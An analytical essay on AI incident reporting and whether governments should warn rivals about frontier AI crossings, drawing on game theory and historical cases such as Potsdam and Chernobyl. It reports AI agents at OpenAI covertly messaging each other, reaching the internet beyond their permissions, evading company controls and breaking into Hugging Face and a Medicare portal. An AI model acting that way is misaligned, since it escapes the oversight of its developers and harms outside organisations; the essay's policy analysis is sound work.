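California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services after discovering it. They have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Critical safety incidents include deaths and injuries from a loss of control. They also include a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed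 to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in 2027, allows 72 hours. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay".

The Medicare breach injured nobody, so it would probably fall outside most of California's definition. If the law had covered it, OpenAI would have had to report it by 27 August at the latest, two weeks before it emailed Services Australia. The attack on Hugging Face comes closer to meeting the definition because the agents evaded OpenAI's controls, but lawyers could argue about whether the agents deceived the company and how much the risk of catastrophe had grown.

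None of these incident rules would have required Anthropic to report that Mythos had become very good at hacking. Another part of the California law comes closer, requiring large developers to send the state summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. But Mythos went from first internal use to public announcement in 42 days, so a quarterly summary could have arrived after the announcement. The reports also go to officials in Sacramento and Brussels, rather than to the officials in Washington who would send an American warning to Beijing.

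For now, what outsiders learn depends largely on what companies choose to disclose. OpenAI volunteered its concerns about Astra in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, while Google kept quiet about Gemini's intrusions until a newspaper found out. But OpenAI has not been fully open either. On 16 September, it published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, along with six reports. Tom's Hardware noted that the reports did not include the Medicare breach, which OpenAI had told Services Australia about six days earlier. The framework puts cases that affect other organisations on a "Slow Track", which may be sensible while a weakness is still open to attack. Australia is considering a law that would make companies report AI-related security incidents, and OpenAI told the inquiry that it would welcome one.

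These gaps also affect what a recipient can learn from silence. The share of crossings that a sender reports, written earlier as $r$, depends on the share that laboratories detect ($d$), the share of those that they report to their government ($g$), and the share of those that the government passes on ($s$):

$$r = d \times g \times s$$

Suppose, using invented figures, that laboratories detect 60% of crossings and report 70% of those, and that the government passes on 90% of the reports. The recipient then hears about only 38% of crossings. Silence lowers the confident recipient's belief to 85%, compared with 47% in the earlier example, and the doubtful recipient's to 13%, compared with 2%.

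Even if the government passed on everything it knew, the recipient would hear about only 42% of crossings, well short of the roughly 74% at which the confident recipient would call off its emergency programme. An honest government with badly informed officials could therefore fail to reassure a rival, which might mistake the government's ignorance for secrecy.

### What developers do not know about their own models

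Reporting laws cannot make a laboratory disclose what it has not found out. *Anthropic AI models hacked 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (O'Neill and Ghaffary) quotes Anthropic explaining that it tests models before release because it does not yet know what they can do. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, similarly told reporters that models are now capable in so many ways that a company can lose track of how good they are in any one area (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*).

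The Mythos system card shows this uncertainty in several ways. Anthropic found mistakes late in its testing that had put it at risk of underestimating the model's abilities. Mythos also did so well on many of the objectively scored tests that Anthropic could no longer learn much from them about its limits, and had to rely more on trends and staff judgement. Anthropic's threshold for known chemical and biological weapons is whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use them. The company thought it was hard to be confident either way about whether a model passed this threshold. It applied strong safeguards anyway, which is reasonable for a company, but a government would still have no clear answer to share with other states.

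A laboratory's staff can also have information that its leaders lack. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw agents leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet when they should not have been able to. On 5 July, after the agents had caused an outage, OpenAI opened a security investigation, but the people in charge of it did not know that the agents had been communicating or how much this mattered. The company made repairs and restarted its tests, and the attack on Hugging Face followed within days. If the US government had asked on 6 July whether the agents were under control, different OpenAI employees would have given different answers.

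All this weakens the idea that a warning would give away a well-kept secret, because the sender may not have one. It also means that a warning could understate the danger, and that a rival with different tests could know more about a released model than its developer does. Even a recipient that fully trusts the sender should therefore be more cautious about a report that a model has not crossed a threshold than about a report that it has.

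### Whether spies already have these facts

One objection is that a laboratory's secrets are secret only from the public, so rivals already know most of what a warning would contain. The Mythos leak gives this objection some support. *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the store needed no login and would return unpublished files to anyone who knew how to ask. Fortune's reporters and two outside researchers saw the draft before Anthropic closed the store, and an intelligence service that routinely searches for such mistakes could have seen it first. If so, the secret would have lasted less than 30 days for at least one government, though how much less depends on when Anthropic put the draft there.

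The restrictions on Mythos did not hold perfectly either. Tom's Hardware (2026) reported that unauthorised users got access to the model after a chain of breaches of other companies' software tools. Anyone who could use Mythos did not need to rely on Anthropic's description of it. Hackers linked to the Chinese state already had experience with older Claude models. Nolan described how a state-sponsored group used Claude Code to try to infiltrate about 30 organisations before Anthropic caught it. That group had presumably learned a good deal about how well Claude could hack.

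Some facts would still be out of a spy's reach, because nobody at the laboratory had noticed them. A spy who read every internal report at OpenAI in early July would probably have found nothing about the Medicare portal. The evidence was in the company's records, but a foreign agency could hardly have copied and searched so much material unnoticed. OpenAI is now using about 7,000 specialised processors, at more than $500,000 a day, to search around 50 petabytes of data for such incidents. But a spy on the team that saw the agents' messages in May would have known something that the leaders of the July investigation did not, and that Washington may not have known either.

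Public evidence cannot show which of these possibilities is closer to the truth. A government that had read the Mythos draft in early March would have had good reason to act as if it had not, to protect the method it had used. The lack of a visible Chinese reaction before 26 March is therefore very weak evidence about whether Chinese intelligence had the draft. Discovered spies and reported leaks show only the minimum that has leaked. Better evidence would have to come from non-public records, such as logs of who had searched Anthropic's store before the reporters did, or the intelligence services' files.

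## The view that official confirmation matters even when the fact is known

The view that confirmation matters rests on cases in which a warning changes what a government can do with a fact it already has. Suppose that Chinese intelligence officers had found Anthropic's draft announcement of Claude Mythos Preview a few weeks before the reporters did. They would have learned nothing new about American technology from a US warning in mid-March 2026 that the model existed. But before the warning, they could not have raised the subject with Washington without hinting at how they knew, and colleagues in other ministries might have doubted their report.

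### Settling an argument inside the recipient's government

As the DeepSeek surprise suggested, one part of a government may not know what another part knows. Suppose the two recipients in the earlier example were an intelligence service that is 90% sure of a crossing and an industry ministry in the same government that is only 20% sure. If an emergency programme needs the consent of both, and each wants to be at least 70% sure before consenting, the ministry will withhold its consent and the programme will not start. A warning that both fully believed would end the disagreement and start the programme, even though an outsider could fairly have said that this government already knew.

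The effect is weaker if officials treat the warning as fallible evidence. If a warning is nine times as likely after a real crossing as without one, it raises the service's confidence that a crossing happened from 90% to 99%, and the ministry's from 20% to 69%, just short of the level the ministry wants. The officials who most need persuading also have the best excuse to say that the rival is bluffing.

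In this mechanism, confirmation matters for the ordinary reason that it tells the ministry something new. The other arguments for confirmation are more distinctive because they would apply even if every official involved were already certain of the fact.

### Making a fact common knowledge

Two governments can both be sure of a fact without either knowing whether the other is sure of it. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) defined a fact as common knowledge between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that, and so on without end.

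The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a waiter who spills gravy on a guest's evening gown. She glares at him, so he knows that she knows he was at fault. He apologises anyway, because he wants her to know that he knows it too. A government whose runaway AI agent has turned up in a foreign network is in much the same position. Its warning might add little to what the other government knows about the break-in, but it would show that the sender also knew about it and accepted that the agent came from its side.

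Announcing a known fact can let people work out something new. In a two-person version of another of the encyclopedia's examples, both diners at a picnic have sauce on their faces. Each can see the other's face but not their own, so both know that at least one person is messy. The cook announces this fact and says he will keep ringing a bell until everyone who is messy has wiped their face. Nobody moves at the first ring. Each diner then reasons that if their own face were clean, the other would have seen no sauce, realised they were the messy one and wiped their face at the first ring. Both therefore wipe their faces at the second ring. Without the announcement, neither could have concluded anything from the other's inaction.

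Common knowledge matters most for what Chwe (2001), in *Rational Ritual*, calls coordination problems, in which each person wants to join an action only if the others do. He argues that public ceremonies help solve them by letting everyone in a crowd see that the rest have received the same message. He also imagines two colleagues on a packed bus who hope to leave only if they can go together. A friend calls from the pavement, inviting them for a drink. Even if both hear the friend, each stays on the bus because neither can tell whether the other heard.

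The United States and China could have a similar problem with a dangerous type of AI agent. Each might be willing to make its companies restrict the agent if the other did the same. But if both privately knew about the danger and neither was sure that the other took it seriously, neither would impose the restrictions. A warning that the recipient acknowledged would remove that doubt.

A warning would not help if either government preferred to race while the other held back. The encyclopedia retells a story by David Hume about two farmers whose corn ripens at different times and who would both gain by helping each other with the harvest. The one whose corn ripens later foresees that her neighbour will have no reason to return the favour once his crop is in. So she does not help him, he does not help her, and both lose part of their crop. They fail to cooperate because they understand their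 situation perfectly, not because they lack information.

The form of the warning also matters, because the sender has to know that it arrived. OpenAI's email to Services Australia sat unread for almost 36 hours, and during that time OpenAI could not assume that anyone in Canberra knew about the breach. Aumann's example of common knowledge is an event where two people are present and see each other, and a meeting or video call comes close to that. Chwe adds that people need shared symbols, so that each knows how the other will understand the message. Washington and Beijing have not even agreed on a name for the technology.

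Aumann's main result is that if two people start from the same probabilities and their later estimates are common knowledge, those estimates must be equal, even if the two have seen different evidence. He gives the example of a coin of unknown bias. One person sees it land heads once and estimates the chance of heads on the next toss at two-thirds, while the other sees it land tails once and estimates one-third. When they tell each other their estimates, each can work out what the other saw, and both settle on one half.

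The result can fail if two parties know each other's estimates but the estimates are not common knowledge, as might happen between two governments with good spies. If American and Chinese testers had reached different verdicts on the same model, a direct exchange could therefore lead them to agree when espionage might not. But the theorem assumes that both sides start with the same beliefs, and an exchange makes their estimates common knowledge only if they trust each other's reports. Neither condition can be relied on between these two governments.

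### Acting without exposing a source

A government that learned something by spying often cannot use it openly. Carnegie and Carson, in *Secrets in Global Governance*, call this a disclosure dilemma because revealing the information would help states cooperate but also let others change their behaviour in harmful ways. People who discover that their calls are tapped find another way to talk, and an exposed human source may go to prison or die. In 1978 the United States had clear signs that Pakistan had misled it about a secret nuclear weapons programme. American officials recognised that publicity would help other countries act against Pakistan, but they kept the evidence to themselves.

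A government that goes public still chooses which sources to reveal. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy released photographs taken by U-2 spy planes but kept quiet about Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence officer who was passing information to the Americans and the British. According to War on the Rocks, the choice was probably easier because the Soviet Union already knew about the U-2. Even so, Carnegie and Carson quote a March 1963 memo in which CIA analysts complained that the release would let the Soviets "know exactly what mistakes to avoid".

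An official warning eases this dilemma for the recipient. Suppose a spy had told Beijing that an American model could break into a certain type of router. An order to replace those routers in every ministry would make American counterintelligence officers wonder what had prompted it. After a US warning about attacks on routers, the same order would look like a normal response. Carnegie and Carson's theory is about states that report violations of international rules, so applying it here extends it, but they do observe that disclosure does little harm when a source is bound to be exposed anyway.

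A warning lets a state act on what its spies have already told it without exposing them, but only on the details the warning includes. If Washington had mentioned only cyberattacks in general and Beijing replaced exactly the right routers the next morning, Washington would still have reason to suspect a spy.

Carnegie and Carson's own solution is an international organisation that can keep secrets. In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Carnegie and Carson (2019) found that states shared more intelligence with the International Atomic Energy Agency once it became better at protecting it, and that the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, also thought such sharing critical to verifying arms control, despite the risks to intelligence services and inspectors. The US-China channel is bilateral and has no trusted intermediary, so a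 recipient that wants to discuss what its spies have found must do so with the government they were spying on.

### What the decision to warn reveals

A warning is also evidence about the sender. In the earlier example, a recipient that had expected few warnings was surprised mostly by the sender's willingness to report. The recipient may also learn that the sender sees an ability as a danger. Chinese analysts who knew from a system card that an American model was very good at hacking might have assumed that Washington was simply pleased about it. According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, Bessent said that one aim of the dialogue was to prevent misunderstandings.

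Intentions matter most during an incident. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company, a call from Washington before Beijing complained would be some evidence of an accident, since an attacker would usually prefer to stay hidden. But an attacker who expected to be discovered within hours could make the same call, and a channel for reporting runaway agents would give it an excuse. The call is more convincing if it comes before the recipient could have noticed the break-in.

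### How far interests can diverge before words stop working

Economists call a message cheap talk if sending it does not in itself make the sender worse off and the recipient cannot verify it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) presents the standard model, in which a sender knows something that the recipient does not, the recipient acts on the message, and both care about the outcome. In this model, the sender in effect reports only a range within which the truth lies. Under certain assumptions, the messages are more informative when the two sides' preferences are closer.

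In a simple version, the recipient considers every level of the sender's AI from 0 to 100 equally likely, and wants to match its response to the true level. The sender wants a response $b$ points lower, which would be enough to protect hospitals but not enough to start a crash programme. Each side considers a response that is too strong as bad as one that is too weak by the same amount. If the recipient believed exact reports and $b$ were 10, a sender whose AI was at level 80 would report 70. The recipient would learn to add 10, the sender would understate further, and the reports would soon mean nothing.

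A coarser report can survive. If the sender says only "low" or "high", the recipient responds with the middle of that range. At the boundary $x$ between the ranges, the response that the sender wants must lie halfway between the two it could get:

$$x - b = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{x}{2} + \frac{x+100}{2}\right), \quad \text{so} \quad x = 50 + 2b$$

When $b$ is 10, the boundary is 70. "Low" brings a response of 35 and "high" a response of 85. The sender at 80, who wants 70, now tells the truth because 85 is closer to 70 than 35 is. The table shows the most a sender could credibly report for different values of $b$.

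| How far the sender wants to lower the response | Most detailed credible report | Average information |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | The exact level | Everything |
| 5 points | Below 53, 53 to 87, or above 87 | 1.4 bits |
| 10 points | Below 70 or above 70 | 0.9 bits |
| 25 points or more | Nothing | 0 bits |

Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare explain that complete honesty is possible when sender and recipient want the same thing, but that messages convey no information when one's gain is always the other's loss. *An experimental study of strategic information transmission* reports that as players' preferences moved apart, their messages became less informative and their actions matched the facts less often. The effect on actions was weak for small changes in preferences and much stronger for large ones.

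The sender in the table is hiding a lead. A sender that wants to deter its rival would instead like to seem stronger than it is. With the same 10-point gap, the boundary falls to 30, so "high" covers everything from 30 to 100. The recipient therefore learns less from a claim of great strength when it comes from a government that wants to look strong than when it comes from one that would rather look weak. American officials could have both motives, since they might want Beijing to be wary of provoking them but not so alarmed that it races. If Chinese analysts cannot tell which motive is stronger, they have reason to discount claims of both strength and weakness.

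A government could also exaggerate a danger to make its rival slow down. It might warn that a promising training method produces systems that escape control, while its own laboratories keep using it. The obvious way to test such a warning is to check whether the sender has stopped using the method too.

The American and Chinese governments have partly shared interests. Neither gains much if a runaway agent shuts down a hospital, but each would like to be ahead. The model implies that unsupported statements about a loss of control could be fairly informative, while unsupported statements about capability would convey little. This unexpectedly helps the defenders of warnings, because a warning may reveal little about the sender's lead if the recipient does not believe what it says about capability.

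### What would make a warning believable

Governments have a poor record when they ask others to take their word. The University of Chicago podcast episode *When governments share their secrets and when they don't* recalls that Colin Powell, then US secretary of state, told the UN Security Council in February 2003 that "solid sources" supported his statements about Iraq. MITRE's *Radical Transparency* (2024) describes how the intelligence failures before the Iraq War shattered trust, and how years of vague American statements without raw data failed to restore it. Rivals have more reason than allies to fear that the United States will use intelligence to manipulate their decisions, and even allies can fear this, according to Byman (2025).

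Evidence that the recipient can check is the most direct remedy. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places most theories of communication at one of two extremes, where people either can withhold information but cannot lie about it, or can lie freely. Incident warnings are closer to the first extreme. If Washington named the affected server and the hour of the break-in, Chinese engineers could check their own logs. A warning about an unreleased model is closer to the second, because the evidence sits on a company's computers in California. If the sender handed over a software flaw that the model had found, the recipient could confirm that the flaw was real, but not that the model had found it without human help.

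A sender can also make its message more credible by giving up something of value along with it. *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* (Kartik, 2005) builds on earlier work showing that messages can support more outcomes when the sender can do this. Pausing a valuable training run would be such a sacrifice, if the rival could verify the pause. An embarrassing admission could serve the same purpose. A government that says one of its companies lost control of an agent invites demands for compensation and awkward questions at home, so it has little reason to invent the story unless the truth is worse.

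A warning also carries more weight when an official tester backs it, but neither government is well equipped to provide that backing. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, a commentary on the US-China channel, note that the main US agency for testing AI has a budget of only $15 million a year, against nearly $90 million for its British counterpart. Yet American developers released 59 notable models in 2025, while British developers released one. It is also unclear what part the US government would play in validating the companies' own tests. China has stronger powers over its companies but no specialised central testing body, and it divides supervision among several ministries and agencies. If officials only pass on what a company told them, their confirmation adds little to the company's own statement.

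### What confirmation tells a rival about its spies

Confirmation can also help a rival to judge its sources. Suppose a government is unsure whether its spy in a laboratory is reliable. As in the earlier example, a good spy would report a crossing in 80% of cases where one had happened and 10% where none had. A worthless spy would report one half the time, whether or not it had happened. The government initially thinks the spy is equally likely to be good or worthless, and puts the chance of a crossing at 20%. When the spy reports a crossing, the government's confidence that the spy is good falls from 50% to 32%, because a crossing seemed unlikely. If an official warning then confirms the crossing, that confidence rises to 62%.

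Details make this much worse for the sender. If the spy had also named the month when the model crossed the threshold, and the warning gave the same month, the rival's confidence in the spy would rise to 95%, assuming that a good spy always gets the month right and a worthless one guesses. The rival could then rely on everything else the spy had reported, including matters that the warning left out. The sender must therefore choose between a precise warning that the rival can check and a vague one that reveals less about whether the rival's spies are reliable.

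The sender may learn from the recipient's reaction. A government that is not surprised by startling news may already have heard it, as Stalin had when Truman told him at Potsdam in 1945 about a powerful new weapon.

### The cost of open acknowledgement

Governments sometimes know about a rival's actions and prefer not to mention them. By early 1952, American intelligence agencies had concluded that the United States and the Soviet Union were fighting an air war over North Korea. As many as 30,000 Russians were involved, flying more than 150 aircraft in daily combat missions. Moscow had good reason to assume that Washington would notice, yet both governments kept the fighting secret, and the American documents became public only about half a century later. *Keeping the Adversary's Secrets Secret* (Winter-Levy, 2019) describes the episode in a review of *Secret Wars*, by the political scientist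 Austin Carson. Carson told a University of Chicago interviewer that the two sides never sat down and agreed to stay silent, but each had its own reasons for doing so.

Carson's explanation is that both wanted to stop a limited war from growing. He thought the main dangers were that hawks at home might force leaders to retaliate and that each side might misread the other's intentions. An AI warning can reduce the risk of a misreading by explaining what happened, but if it becomes public, it gives hawks grounds to demand a response. Chinese officials who had several times quietly removed American agents from minor networks might have to protest about the next one if Washington announced it. In Australia, a breach that Services Australia rated as low impact led to a parliamentary inquiry.

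Acknowledgement can have legal effects too. Winter-Levy cites the legal scholar Alexandra Perina, who has argued that covert acts cannot count as evidence of the state practice that forms customary international law when states refuse to admit them. Other countries could later cite a formal warning as evidence of what governments accept they should report.

A confidential channel avoids some of these drawbacks by letting two governments make a fact common knowledge between themselves without telling their publics. But AI secrets are harder to keep than the Korean secret was, because private companies hold much of the evidence and can publish it. OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents on 20 July, and the public knew the next day.

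Third countries may also react. Carnegie and Carson, in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, found that US leaders hid what they knew about other states' nuclear programmes when they thought the progress was irreversible and likely to make more countries break the rules. Publicity could encourage violations by showing that they were common, and so making them seem less shameful, or by alerting a country to a direct threat. The first effect has little relevance to AI while no agreed international rule forbids crossing a capability threshold. The second could apply if news of a US warning reached a government that had not known how far American laboratories had got. Carnegie and Carson also found that concealment can be dangerous, because countries that discover how much a monitor has hidden may stop trusting it to enforce the rules.

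## How much past warnings told states that already had other sources

There is no public record of an AI warning through the US-China channel, so any test of the three views has to use older cases. In each of the five below, a government or an international body could learn about a danger from both official statements and other sources. Only the first, President Truman's remark to Stalin at Potsdam, closely resembles a warning about a capability crossing.

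### Truman's remark to Stalin

On 16 July 1945, American scientists tested the first atomic bomb in New Mexico. The next day, the leaders of the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began a conference at Potsdam. The Soviet Union was an ally, but the Americans and British had kept it out of the bomb project, and Truman's advisers disagreed about whether to tell Stalin about the bomb before it fell on Japan. Gordin recounts in *How Much Did Stalin Know?* that James Byrnes, the secretary of state, at first wanted to say nothing. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, worried that the allies would stop being frank with each other if the United States used the bomb without telling Stalin. Churchill also opposed telling Stalin at first, but after hearing that the test had worked, he thought the news might help in the negotiations.

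Truman walked over to Stalin during a pause on the evening of 24 July. Nobody has found an official record of what he said, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editor's Note* on the conversation, so historians depend on memoirs. Truman wrote that he "casually mentioned" a new weapon of unusual destructive force. Byrnes, who heard this from Truman, wrote that Truman also told Stalin the United States planned to use the bomb very soon unless Japan surrendered. Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, remembered that Truman did not call it an atomic bomb. In the American accounts, Stalin answered that he was glad to hear it and hoped the United States would use it, and he asked no questions.

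Soviet spies had told Stalin about the Manhattan Project three years before Truman learned of it, according to the US Department of Energy's *Potsdam Note*. Stalin also had his own bomb project under the physicist Igor Kurchatov. Averell Harriman, the American ambassador in Moscow, later supposed that the only surprise for the Soviets was that the test had succeeded. Stalin could therefore have learned from Truman's remark at most that the bomb worked, that the Americans meant to use it soon, and that Truman was willing to mention it. If Stalin had already thought a successful test 80% likely (an invented figure), learning that the bomb worked would have given him 0.32 bits of information.

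The Americans badly misjudged how much Stalin already knew about the atomic bomb. Byrnes took Stalin's calm to mean that Stalin had not grasped the importance of the news, and still thought so in 1958. Truman insisted in 1959 that Stalin had known "no more about it than the man in the moon". A sender estimating how much a warning will reveal may be completely wrong about what the recipient already knows, and the recipient's reaction may not reveal the mistake.

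It is harder to establish whether the remark changed Soviet policy. According to Marshal Georgy Zhukov, who was at Potsdam, Stalin took Molotov aside that evening and said they needed to talk to Kurchatov about speeding up the work. Gordin concludes that Truman appears to have accelerated the Soviet bomb. The timing gives this some support because, if Zhukov's account is right, Stalin wanted to go faster 13 days before the bombing of Hiroshima showed him what the weapon could do to a city.

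But Zhukov's account shows only an intention, and Gordin does not identify any money, staff or orders that followed from the remark rather than from Hiroshima. The bombing would also have given Stalin a much stronger reason to hurry, whatever Truman had said. At most, the remark alone could plausibly have made an acceleration that was coming anyway start about two weeks earlier.

Stalin already knew about the bomb when Truman mentioned it at Potsdam, which supports the view that rivals already know. The episode shows little benefit from official confirmation, but mainly because Truman confirmed so little. He left his interpreter behind to make the conversation look unimportant, and he spoke so vaguely that he came away believing Stalin had not understood. Because Truman did not know that Stalin knew, the remark did not make the bomb common knowledge between them. It also did not bring the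 frankness that Stimson had hoped for, since Zhukov thought Truman was attempting "political blackmail".

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention that banned biological weapons, then from the mid-1970s built a huge research organisation, Biopreparat, to develop them. The Soviet government denied having a weapons programme and claimed that Biopreparat's work was civilian. An honest declaration would have informed the United States and Britain, among other states, but they received none for well over a decade.

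Western governments strongly suspected that the Soviet Union had a biological weapons programme ten years before they learned how big it was. In 1979, anthrax broke out in a neighbourhood of Sverdlovsk just downwind from a military biological facility. Soviet officials blamed natural causes such as tainted meat, while the CIA blamed weapons research, according to The Spectator (1993). In late October 1989, Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's main institutes, defected to Britain and described the programme's scale and its work on genetically engineered germs.

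The British and American ambassadors delivered a formal protest in Moscow on 14 May 1990, based on Pasechnik's information. Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, used internal Soviet documents to describe the government's reaction. In January, the Foreign Ministry had cautiously proposed telling the West that the Sverdlovsk outbreak was under investigation and exchanging some information. Defence Minister Dmitri Yazov objected that this would contradict everything the Soviet Union had said, and the ministry backed down. After the protest, officials met twice to draft talking points for Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze to use with his American counterpart in August. The talking points included the sentence "We have no biological weapons." British and American experts visited some of the sites in January 1991 and left more suspicious than when they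 arrived.

Of the five cases, this one best supports the view that the most important facts stay inside the state. Spy satellites, a suspicious epidemic and years of effort by two capable intelligence services had not revealed the size of the Soviet programme. The West would have learned a great deal from an honest Soviet declaration in 1985.

After Pasechnik defected, the West would have learned much less from the same declaration about whether the programme existed, though perhaps still a lot about work outside his own institute. A single well-placed source made much of a possible warning redundant, but he arrived more than a decade late, so the view that rivals already know fits only the period after his defection.

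The protest also tests whether it helps for each side to know what the other knows. Once the ambassadors had spoken, Soviet leaders knew that the West knew, and within months they had little reason to doubt how much. They kept denying what the West knew. Such shared knowledge may help two governments that both want to cooperate, but it did not persuade the Soviet government to tell the truth, which would have exposed its earlier lies.

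Even a franker leader might have struggled to give an accurate warning. The day after the protest, Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member in charge of the defence industry, sent President Gorbachev what Hoffman calls a very selective memo on the programme. Hoffman concludes that Soviet officials lied to each other and their president as well as to the outside world. In the earlier formula for how many crossings a recipient hears about, this failure occurs at the step where the people doing the work report to their own government.

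Even a true statement can fail to inform a rival that doesn't believe it. The United States announced in November 1969 that it was giving up its biological weapons, and it finished destroying its stocks in 1971. The Soviet government apparently could not believe that the Americans would be so foolish, and it treated the Biological Weapons Convention as worthless. The announcement and the destruction of the stocks seem to have barely changed Soviet beliefs about the American programme.

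### Chernobyl: what instruments could detect

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. Moscow had still not told its neighbours two days later, when a radiation alarm went off at the Forsmark nuclear power station in Sweden. The staff at first assumed that their own plant had leaked, according to Kyiv Post's *When Sweden Got Wind of an Apocalypse* (2026).

Within hours, Sweden's national defence research institute had found that the radioactivity came from a reactor accident, not a nuclear bomb, and calculations of the air's path pointed towards Lithuania, Belarus and Ukraine. Jensen and Lindhe report in *Monitoring the fallout* that suspicion first fell on the wrong power station, Ignalina in Lithuania, which is much closer to Sweden than Chernobyl is. Sweden also had some 25 monitoring stations, set up in the late 1950s to track fallout from weapons tests, and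 these showed how radiation levels were changing across the country.

Swedish diplomats asked the Soviet authorities about a serious accident in the south-west of the Soviet Union. The authorities denied it, and the diplomats asked again without success. Christer Persson, a meteorologist who had traced the air back to that region, began to doubt his calculation, which was correct, and worried that he had caused a political crisis. At 9 p.m., after six hours of denials by Time magazine's count, a newsreader on Moscow television read a four-sentence statement that named Chernobyl and acknowledged damage to one reactor.

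Persson had been right since the afternoon, but the denials had made him less sure of what his evidence showed. The statement confirmed his conclusion and restored his confidence. It also let Swedish officials stop searching for the source and concentrate on the fallout.

### Chernobyl: what the best-equipped rival missed

The United States first learned of the Chernobyl accident from the Soviet news agency Tass, according to a Pentagon spokesman quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Satellites Keep Watch on Reactor*, even though American spy satellites could photograph objects as small as a grapefruit. Analysts then searched their stored images and found pictures of the reactor building from before and just after the explosion. The satellites had collected far more images than anyone could examine, which is also why analysts had taken more than a year to notice the construction of a huge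 radar station at Krasnoyarsk.

The CIA's *Implications of the Chernobyl Disaster*, a top-secret report from soon after the accident, called it disturbing that US intelligence had no evidence of the accident before the Swedish disclosures and the Soviet announcement. The disaster happened in an area that NATO watched closely for signs of war. As with the DeepSeek surprise, having the information on file was not enough, and Washington would have learned something new from a Soviet warning on 26 April despite the photographs.

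Even after the announcement, outsiders knew little about conditions at the plant. CIA analysts had heard rumours of hundreds or thousands of deaths, while Moscow admitted to two. The analysts could not tell whether people living nearby had left in time. They thought the burning graphite in the reactor was still releasing radioactive material, but had little basis for predicting how long the release would continue.

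| Fact | How outsiders first learned it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Radioactive material had escaped | Swedish instruments | Morning of 28 April |
| It came from a reactor, not a bomb | Swedish analysis of the fallout | 28 April |
| It came from the western Soviet Union | Swedish wind calculations | 28 April |
| Which power station was responsible | Soviet statement | Evening of 28 April |
| Damage to the building | American satellite images | After the Soviet statement |
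| Detailed sequence and cause | Soviet report in Vienna | 25–29 August |

The Soviet Union's neighbours did not need all of these facts to protect themselves. Sweden relied on its own measurements when it advised people against drinking rainwater from open surfaces and had farmers keep cows indoors where the grass was too radioactive. A prompt warning would have given Sweden up to two more days to prepare, and a forecast of further releases could have helped it plan, but it would still have had to measure what had fallen on its fields.

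### Chernobyl: the cause

Moscow told the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency on 9 May that it was willing to provide information, according to the IAEA. At a meeting in Vienna in August, a delegation of 28 Soviet specialists led by Valery Legasov presented the first published account of the accident. Until then, foreign experts had based their explanations on incomplete published information about the reactor's design. Physics Today's *Soviets Assess Cause of Chernobyl Accident* (1986) called the Soviet report very frank and said it heavily blamed the plant's staff for breaking operating rules. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why the Chernobyl reactor failed* reported that the delegation also described major deficiencies in the design.

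International experts found this account plausible and did not develop alternatives, although they recognised that some existed. They also lacked the evidence to judge whether the rules the operators had broken were suitable for such a reactor. Later Soviet studies led them to revise their conclusions in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992). One problem was the design of the control rods, which operators lower into the core to slow the reaction. Most of the rods had a length of graphite hanging beneath them. When a fully raised rod began to fall, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the channel, which at first strengthened the reaction there. An emergency shutdown could therefore briefly make matters worse. The IAEA (1993) summarised the revision as a shift in emphasis from the operators' actions to the faulty design of the rods.

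There is some evidence that Soviet leaders knew more than the delegation stressed. Svetlana Savranskaya of the National Security Archive wrote, in a 2020 text reposted by mashupmaster in *Hidden Cold War History*, that the Politburo knew as early as July 1986 that the design was at fault as well as the staff. If so, the August report was detailed but still leaned towards the explanation that embarrassed the state least. Foreign experts learned a great deal from it, but had no independent source good enough to correct its emphasis.

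Chernobyl partly supports each of the three views. Outsiders discovered the release without a warning, the Soviet Union kept the cause to itself for four months, and official confirmation settled doubts about what Swedish scientists had already concluded. On the afternoon of 28 April, the West knew about the release and the rough direction it came from but almost nothing else, so there is no single answer to whether it "already knew" about Chernobyl.

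### The convention that followed

Governments adopted a treaty on notification in Vienna on 26 September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl accident. The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) requires a state to notify others "forthwith" when an accident on its territory or under its control releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that could cross a border and affect another country's safety. The first message must go to the IAEA and the states that may be affected, and must give the nature and time of the accident and, where appropriate, its exact location.

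The state must then promptly supply the information it has on the following:

- the facility involved and the assumed or established cause
- how the accident is likely to develop
- the amount, composition and height of the release
- weather conditions and the results of environmental monitoring
- protective measures taken or planned outside the site

It must update this information as the emergency develops and answer reasonable requests for more. Each member must name a contact point available at all times.

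The drafters evidently thought instruments in neighbouring countries were not enough. A neighbour could measure some of what is on the list, but only the state with the damaged reactor could report the accident's cause and likely course. The words "assumed or established" also prevent a government from staying silent until it finishes its investigation. OpenAI's delay in telling Australia about the Medicare breach would be hard to justify under such a rule.

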